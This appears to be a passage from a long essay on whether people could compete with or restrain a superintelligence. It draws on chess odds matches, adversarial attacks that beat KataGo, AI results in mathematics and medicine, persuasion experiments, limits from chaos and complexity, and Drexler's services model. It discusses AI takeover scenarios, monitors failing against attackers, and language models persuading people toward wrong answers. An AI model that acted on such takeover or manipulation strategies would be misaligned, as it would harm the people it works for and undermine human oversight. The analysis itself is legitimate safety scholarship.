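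Chess also lets researchers study contests in which the weaker player starts with the larger force, as humanity would against a new superintelligence. In a game at "odds", the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results measure how large a head start the weaker player needs to make up for a gap in skill.

Until recently, an extra knight was more than enough for a grandmaster to beat a chess engine. In 2020 David Smerdon won five of six games against Komodo, a leading engine, which started without a knight. This changed when developers trained a neural network specifically for games it starts with a piece missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2. The table lists that match and several later ones, with times shown as each player's starting allowance plus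 the seconds added after every move.

| Human head start | Human side | Time | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
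| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14 points to Xiong's 20 | 41% |

In the last row, the engine gave up its queen and Xiong gave up a knight. The organizer, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Several grandmasters and nine international masters failed, and Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, had a losing record on his first day. Wins against the engine took more than 70 moves on average.

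Thinking time matters almost as much as extra pieces. In his fastest games, Liang won none, drew four and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In his other four games, he won one and drew three. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, at rook odds, the engine plays about 600 rating points stronger in fast games than in games with 90 minutes a side. In the slower games, a player rated about 2,400 should break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight.

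These estimates show roughly how much extra material makes up for a gap in skill. Suppose the engine's strength on the human scale is 3,500, a round figure chosen for illustration. A grandmaster rated 2,600 would be 900 points behind and, with equal material, should score about half a point in 100 games. With an extra knight, the same grandmaster should score 50. A player rated about 2,400 should break even with an extra rook, so the best players in the world, at about 2,800, should score about 91% with one if they have plenty of time.

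With a large enough head start, people can therefore beat an opponent they could never beat on equal terms, but only if they play very accurately. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90–92%. The engine kept the position complicated until its opponents made mistakes. The five human wins came from players who simplified the game into an ending they knew how to win.

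These games favor the human side in two ways. The human players know from the first move that they are ahead and who their opponent is, and the engine can gain new pieces only as the rules allow. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI would hide its aims and build up resources before anyone knew a contest had begun. There is also no way to measure humanity's lead in people and factories in chess pieces.

### The blind spots of a superhuman Go program

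A program can be stronger than any person on average and still have weaknesses that a poor player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. The attacker could see how KataGo's neural network responded to any position, but not the numbers inside the network.

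The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This attacker found a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

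The new attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

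The attacker loses even to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle. If the attacker were rated 2,000 points below KataGo, its expected score would be one point in about 100,000 games.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records. He then played without computer help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent. Other players have used the ring attack to beat several leading Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

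KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses by training new attackers against each.

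| Defense | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
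| The same nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the third defended system won only 4% when that system searched 4,096 positions. Protecting KataGo against any attack the developers already knew was also easy. But this protection did not extend to new attacks, even though a novice can learn in minutes how to avoid every version of the ring.

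A rating measures a player's average performance against its usual opponents, while reliability depends on how it does against the opponent that suits it worst. KataGo's average performance improved enormously, but it did not become safe against such opponents. Tseng and colleagues argue that if reliability is so hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings.

This gives some hope that people could compete with a superintelligence, since it too might have flaws that weaker opponents can exploit. But conditions in the Go studies favored the attackers, who could play as many games as they needed against a copy that did not change or interfere with their practice. A hostile system would have good reason to prevent such practice. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no human player had exploited the flaw before a machine found it.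 People won with the help of another AI, which they were free to train.

The same finding is a problem for people who rely on a superhuman system to protect them. An AI that guards a bank or monitors other AI systems may work almost perfectly for years and then fail repeatedly against the first attacker that finds its weakness.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has exact rules, as games do, but researchers do not know in advance whether a problem has a solution they can find. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 235, and settled special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed. The average result took about as much computing power as three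 hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

The 6% success rate was on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, so it is better compared with the rate at which people solve such problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the annual rate was 16 times as high as in the best earlier year. AI alone solved some of the problems, and people who relied heavily on it solved others.

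Among the top 300 problems, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This weakens one possible reason for discounting the AI results, which is that a computer may find a single exception to a conjecture by searching through more cases than a person could.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers, lie on a single line. Their location determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

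Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) says the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. No one could read that much, so a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says developers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People still had to make sure that the code proved the right statement. Two independent tools compared the statement in the proof with the version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

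*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In that respect, mathematics in late 2026 looks more like chess in 2005 than chess today, because people can still contribute by choosing which approach to pursue, even though the machine does work that its partner can't fully follow.

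On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, one person solved the field's best-known problem at about the same time as the machine. Even so, people have no prospect of matching the number of other problems AI solved that autumn.

The hypothesis had also featured in arguments about superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky's view that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It also considers the possibility that the ability needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models may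 solve the hardest problems in those fields but struggle to plan a wedding.

There is good reason to expect AI to be better at some tasks than others. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A developer can have a model attempt a million proofs and reward the ones that pass the check, but can't do this for a task like planning a wedding. Still, the models' abilities extend beyond mathematics to writing software, finding security flaws and helping design experiments.

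### Diagnosis

Medicine is less exact than mathematics, but cases with known diagnoses still allow a fair test. Microsoft ran an early one in 2025 with MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates AI models as they work through a case. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for a group of 21 American and British doctors. However, the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or textbooks or ask a colleague, an important limitation noted in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

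In a later study, physicians could use reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes simulated cases in which the AI and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests before deciding on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the same journal, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

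The second comparison is more useful for judging everyday medicine, because the journal publishes puzzling cases. The lead of 33 percentage points there is still large, but it is over generalists, and a hospital would usually send a patient with a baffling illness to specialists. The simulation also gives the AI its information in a form it can use, whereas a doctor must notice that a patient is limping, or work out that an embarrassed patient is leaving something out. The results establish that the AI is better than a typical generalist at reasoning from findings to a diagnosis, but not that it could run a clinic.

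### Unfamiliar tasks and paid work

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new. Its small game-like environments come without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

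The rise from under 1% took eight months, so any prediction that machines will long lack a particular ability should be made with caution. But people could already complete the test, so a perfect score shows that a machine has caught up with them, not how far ahead it might be. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results suggests that its performance still depends considerably on the software around the model.

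The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to market competition. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for the next-best models in its table.

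Fable therefore fell short of one paid professional on almost 59% of projects, which is far from outperforming everyone. Clients might still choose it for many of those projects if it is much cheaper, since they do not always need the best work.

Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analyzing a data center. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

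On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Mathematicians can use Lean to catch a bad proof, but no similar program exists for checking whether a report has found the point that matters, and a model that misjudges its own work will not reliably try again when it should.

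Epoch's trial covers the work of one research institute, and grading by colleagues depends partly on taste. A grader who knows the house style may expect it. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models already outperform people in all intellectual work.

### How far the results carry over to real conflicts

By December 2026, machines were clearly better than people at ordinary games of chess and Go. They also solved well-defined mathematical problems much faster than people ever had, and diagnosed written cases better than generalist doctors. They did not outperform people in freelance projects or in the work of a research institute. In general, machines did better than people on tasks whose answers could be checked quickly and reliably, but not on tasks in which someone had to judge what a good answer would be.

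The tasks in a struggle for power vary in how easily their results can be checked. An AI can practice breaking into computers quickly because each attempt either works or fails. Success at holding a coalition of governments together is not easy to check, and an AI could not practice it millions of times, as game programs do, without a very good simulation of the people involved. AI may therefore become superhuman at some parts of a conflict well before others. War and business, which Wiener grouped with chess, lack the complete rules that let a machine learn chess by playing itself.

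In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. People in a real conflict can keep secrets, bring in new allies, cut off supplies or refuse to take part. An AI might do all of these things too, and might be better at some of them. It could also act many times before its opponents responded once. These differences make the outcome of a conflict harder to predict from a game rating, but they don't always favor people.

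Luck also helps the weaker side. If chance alone decides half of all contests and skill decides the rest, the weaker side's expected score at a gap of 800 points rises from 1% to about 25%. But luck helps much less over many contests. In a series of 21 such contests, each with a winner, the weaker side wins the majority less than 1% of the time.

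## Whether there are limits to what intelligence can achieve, 2017–2026

Luck is only one reason a large advantage in skill might bring only a small advantage in results. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet and the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave several other reasons, some of which later writers worked out mathematically. If these critics are right, a system could think far better than any person and still achieve little more, because something other than thinking usually limits what people achieve.

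### Intelligence, environment and culture

Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person 10,000 years ago could not read or write and had few ways to use that gift. In Chollet's view, people achieve more today because they inherit books, tools and institutions, not because their brains are better. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world, as they would if brainpower were decisive.

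Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that because all human brains have the same design and nearly the same size, we can learn little from differences between people about a mind that is 100 times as large or a million times as fast. He thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he had also cited against Hanson, was a better guide. His other example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

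The Go example is limited because a program can't learn what a drug does to the liver by playing against itself. But Chollet's argument also has a gap when applied to current AI, because a language model starts with much of what people have written, and so has a large part of the culture that the gifted person in prehistory lacked. It still lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how the staff of a particular factory keep an old machine running.

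Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but most of those problems have no pattern at all, unlike the ones people care about. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as:

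(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule learns the bias of any coin from experience, which helps unless the coin is fair. Similarly, a general learner can do well in all the environments that actually occur, even though it would fail in a world of pure noise.

Kelly (2017) objected to treating intelligence as a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody calls squirrels more intelligent than people. Kelly expected machines to exceed humans in many dimensions but did not expect any one machine to exceed them in all, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He noted that industrial machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything a body can do. He also asked what evidence there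 was that the limit of intelligence lies far above the human level.

Kelly's industrial comparison is less reassuring than he intended. Handloom weavers lost their living to machines that could do almost nothing except weave, and people in a conflict with AI might face thousands of specialized systems at once. The fact that intelligence is finite also doesn't mean its limit is near the human level. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, found Kelly's case unconvincing for the long run and said machines would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually.

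### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Physics provides a firmer limit. Even a superintelligence could predict a chaotic system only for a limited time, because every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system small errors in one's knowledge of the present grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that many systems are chaotic. They are answering the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work, and could therefore calculate the entire future.

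Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an idealized example. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters, that stand 5 centimeters apart. Imagine two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance apart. They strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so by the time they reach the next disk they are at least five times as far apart. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) meters, grows over 12 bounces to:

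5^12 × 10^(−10) meters ≈ 2.4 centimeters

This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Better instruments would not help, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's starting position and speed much more precisely than this.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an error starts at size ε and grows as ε × e^(kt), and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E, then the forecast horizon T is:

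T = (1/k) × ln(E/ε)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise make the initial error 1,000 times smaller. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, the error then takes ten doublings, or 20 days, to grow back to its old size. Extending the forecast by another 20 days would require measurements a million times as precise as the originals.

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. In a set of slides, the atmospheric scientist Gregory Hakim (2025) cites simulations in which reducing the initial error by up to 90% extended forecasts by about 5 days, to a limit of around 17. The formula would give an extension of 6.6 days for a tenfold reduction, assuming a two-day doubling time. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny disturbances grow quickly in areas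 of rising, condensing air and spread to the largest weather systems after about two weeks. If the smallest errors grow fastest, each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts run with higher numerical precision, some skill remained after 33 days.

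Their method requires knowing the later weather, and nobody has yet found a way to identify such starting conditions in advance. They also tried the adjusted conditions in a second AI model, where the error fell by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's flaws. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent individual storms, where small errors grow quickly. The result is a reason to doubt that anyone knows exactly how far ahead weather can be predicted, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

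Forecasters have not reached this limit yet. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. If errors doubled every two days, gaining one day would be equivalent to reducing them by about 30%. This is a small step compared with the thousandfold improvement above, but even a modest gain can be valuable, since this one gives a city 50% more time to evacuate.

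Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. In the forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter argues that fast reactions can replace foresight. Fusion experiments, for example, use fast automatic controls to contain a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. In Heninger's game, if a machine could correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimeter after every bounce, the ball would be only about half a millimeter off course at the next disk, however long the game lasted.

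This rules out one kind of takeover story. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a scenario in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in possession of deadly factories. No intelligence could predict such a chain. But a reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a capable planner would not need to, because it would choose plans that do not depend on such predictions, as generals do when they keep troops in reserve.

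### Hard problems and good approximations

Some problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power hardly helps. The usual example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs almost two years to try them all. With 25 cities it needs about 10 million years. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about two more cities in the same time.

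The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so the process would stall at once. As in the economists' models of self-improvement, the result depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. Naam also assumes that the AI has no more time or hardware than the team had.

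*Complexity no Bar to AI*, which quotes Naam at length, disputes the larger argument on several grounds. Complexity results usually concern finding an exactly optimal answer in the worst case, while people mostly need a good answer in an ordinary case. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities with methods much better than trying every route. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from removing that last 0.05%. Chess and Go are also hard in this formal sense, yet computers beat the best human players at both.

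Complexity protects people where an approximate answer is worthless. Someone who guesses 99% of an encryption key correctly still cannot read the message. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that this notion of hardness is a sounder guide to what AI can do than vague ideas of intelligence. But it has a serious weakness as a guide to who would win a conflict, because attackers usually get around the hard problem instead of solving it. American intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages by stealing keys, exploiting bugs and tampering with computers while they were being shipped.

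### Experiments that take real time

Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. Simulations can help people choose which experiments to run, but they are faster than the real process only because they leave something out, so people still have to check them against it.

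Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a model. A researcher repeatedly picks an idea to test. With probability β (beta), the researcher identifies the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

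In this model, greater intelligence means only a higher β. A superintelligence with β = 0.9 makes progress 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 if half of all ideas are productive, and 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is. Its advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9/0.1), however rare productive ideas become. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9 units of time to finish its research in a digital field and 902 in a physical field, where each test took 100 times as long.

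The ceiling of nine depends entirely on the value of β given to the ordinary researcher, and would be 100 if β were 0.009. The model also assumes that a more intelligent researcher needs the same tests as everyone else and learns no more from each, although much of the skill in science is in designing one experiment that settles several questions.

Having the money to run many tests at once can also shorten the wait for a result. Suppose that one of 20 new crop varieties resists a disease, and that testing a variety takes a one-year growing season. A farmer who tests them one at a time in random order will need 10.5 years on average to find it. A farmer who can judge crops perfectly will need one year to confirm the choice, and a farmer with 20 fields but no such skill can find the variety in the same time by testing them all at once. However intelligent the farmer, getting the answer in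 a week would require a quicker test.

Vaccines are already close to this limit. People can design an mRNA vaccine in about two days, then take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Designing it instantly would save about half a percent of the total time. But much of that year goes into checking that the vaccine is safe. An AI making a weapon could skip those tests, although it would still have to find out whether the weapon worked. Delays matter least in digital fields, as Luuk acknowledges, and these include computer security.

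### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combined several of these limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that power is what matters for human control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but much more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who use AI.

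In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if research goes quickly. Electric power produced few visible gains in productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings and methods around it, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. A tool for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

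The claim about people with AI assistance is the most important one for competition, and chess is evidence against it, because human partners eventually stopped improving the engines' results. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual in rewarding fast calculation. They argue that in most fields much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves and cannot be reduced, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. Their argument also assumes that the AI assisting people will act in their interests.

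Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion by comparing people in different jobs. Their evidence, which AI Impacts summarizes, includes Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive test scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions, and that a chief executive with AI advisers could therefore compete with an AI. But AI Impacts notes that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for charisma. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

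### Tests of forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions have been falsified or soon will be.

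In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. If the trend continued, models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about 60 questions, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth against mostly human competitors.

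These results were still consistent with the forecasting prediction in 2025, but only narrowly, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.5. Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that AI will do meaningfully better than people, so a tie would not refute them. If the best people are already close to the limit, the models' scores should level off near 0.08. Scores that kept falling below that would count against the prediction.

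The most relevant experiment on persuasion is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues. In the experiment, 1,242 people took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with the quiz taker and argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. When that answer was wrong, the figures were about 46% and 35%.

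Claude therefore cost people money more often than human persuaders did, which counts against the prediction. This evidence is not conclusive, because the sums were small and the people who lost money did not know they were acting against their interests. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized earlier tests because the people being persuaded had to make only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

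A much larger study suggests that persuasiveness increases only slowly with general ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models trained with ten times as much computing power changed people's opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

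Chaos may also limit how well an AI could persuade people. An AI might try to simulate a person's brain and test thousands of sentences on the copy, but AI Impacts estimates that chaotic activity in neurons would make the copy diverge from the original in less than a second. The AI would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human persuaders do. Its rules might still be much better than theirs, since it could learn them from millions of conversations.

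### Being better than the opponent

An AI does not have to reach any of these limits to beat humans, as one commenter on Heninger's pinball example pointed out. If people can forecast an event five days ahead and an AI can forecast it six days ahead, the AI has a day to act before people know what is coming. In a contest such as a stock market, that extra day may be worth more than all the knowledge the two sides share.

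Speed and numbers would help an AI even if the quality of its work could not improve. With enough hardware, an AI no more persuasive than a good human campaigner could hold ten-minute conversations with 10 million voters in an evening. The same conversations would take one campaigner about 830 years at 2,000 working hours a year. An AI that forecasts no better than a superforecaster could make a million forecasts while a human team discusses one. But people can refuse to talk to an AI, and a good forecast is useless to someone who cannot act on it.

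Small advantages can also compound. If one of two equally large companies gains 1% on the other every week, it will be about 1.7 times the other's size after a year and 13 times after five. The compounding stops if the other company copies the leader's methods, if both run short of the same materials, or if customers and governments become alarmed at the leader's size and support its competitor.

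## Whether rival AI systems or governments could hold a superintelligence back, 2019–2026

Competitors and governments can restrain a company that grows too powerful, and some writers hope they could do the same to a superintelligence. Other AI systems might watch it and, if necessary, fight it. A hostile state might sabotage the project before it was finished, or governments might agree that nobody should build a superintelligence. Most of these methods would no longer work once one existed.

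### Many services instead of one agent

Vinge had criticized the engineer Eric Drexler's plans for confining superhuman machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that earlier writers had been too quick to picture superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. He expected "comprehensive AI services" instead, a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. According to LessWrong, such a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

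Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might know more chemistry, history and philosophy than any person, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, they reward it only for using its knowledge to translate. People would combine services to do larger jobs. In cancer research, for example, one system might run experiments in a particular laboratory while another wrote up the results.

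An intelligence explosion could still happen under this scheme, because some services would do AI research and produce better services. But no machine would need to rewrite itself, and people could test each product before releasing it.

Drexler also argued that people would never face a superior machine alone, because the world's other AI systems would together be far more capable than it. Whoever could build one dangerous system could build many others of equal ability and use them to check it. If these services arrived before any dangerous agent did, governments could use them to prepare defenses while nobody was resisting. They could estimate the most that an untrustworthy group could physically do and keep enough force ready to stop it. With those defenses in place, the scheme could still work after a superintelligent agent appeared.

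He conceded that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that rapidly accelerating research might open wide gaps between competing groups. If one laboratory gained a lead equal to years of ordinary progress, the systems outside it might no longer be more powerful together than the ones inside.

### Whether agents would drive out tools

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that limited tools would lose to agents, because agents can act without waiting for a person and learn better by choosing what to read, what to compute and which experiments to run. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's own views, extends the point to whole companies. If a company without human managers does better than one whose managers use AI, owners will have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

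Drexler answered that speed matters most in small, tactical decisions and matters less than quality in strategic ones. A system that can make an excellent strategic decision can just as well suggest excellent options and let a person choose.

This is right about the time that human approval takes. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and an agent needs ten seconds for each, or about 1.4 hours in total. If a person spends ten minutes approving each step, the approvals take 83 hours. If the person approves only the five most important choices, they take 50 minutes. Constant supervision would therefore be a severe competitive disadvantage, while occasional supervision would be a slight one. However, a person who approves only five choices out of 500 has to trust the machine to identify the five that matter most.

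The AI industry of 2026 matches about half of what Drexler described. Many companies offer many systems and keep development separate from the finished product. But their most valuable products are general models that work as agents, because customers want whole jobs done.

### Whether AI systems would join forces

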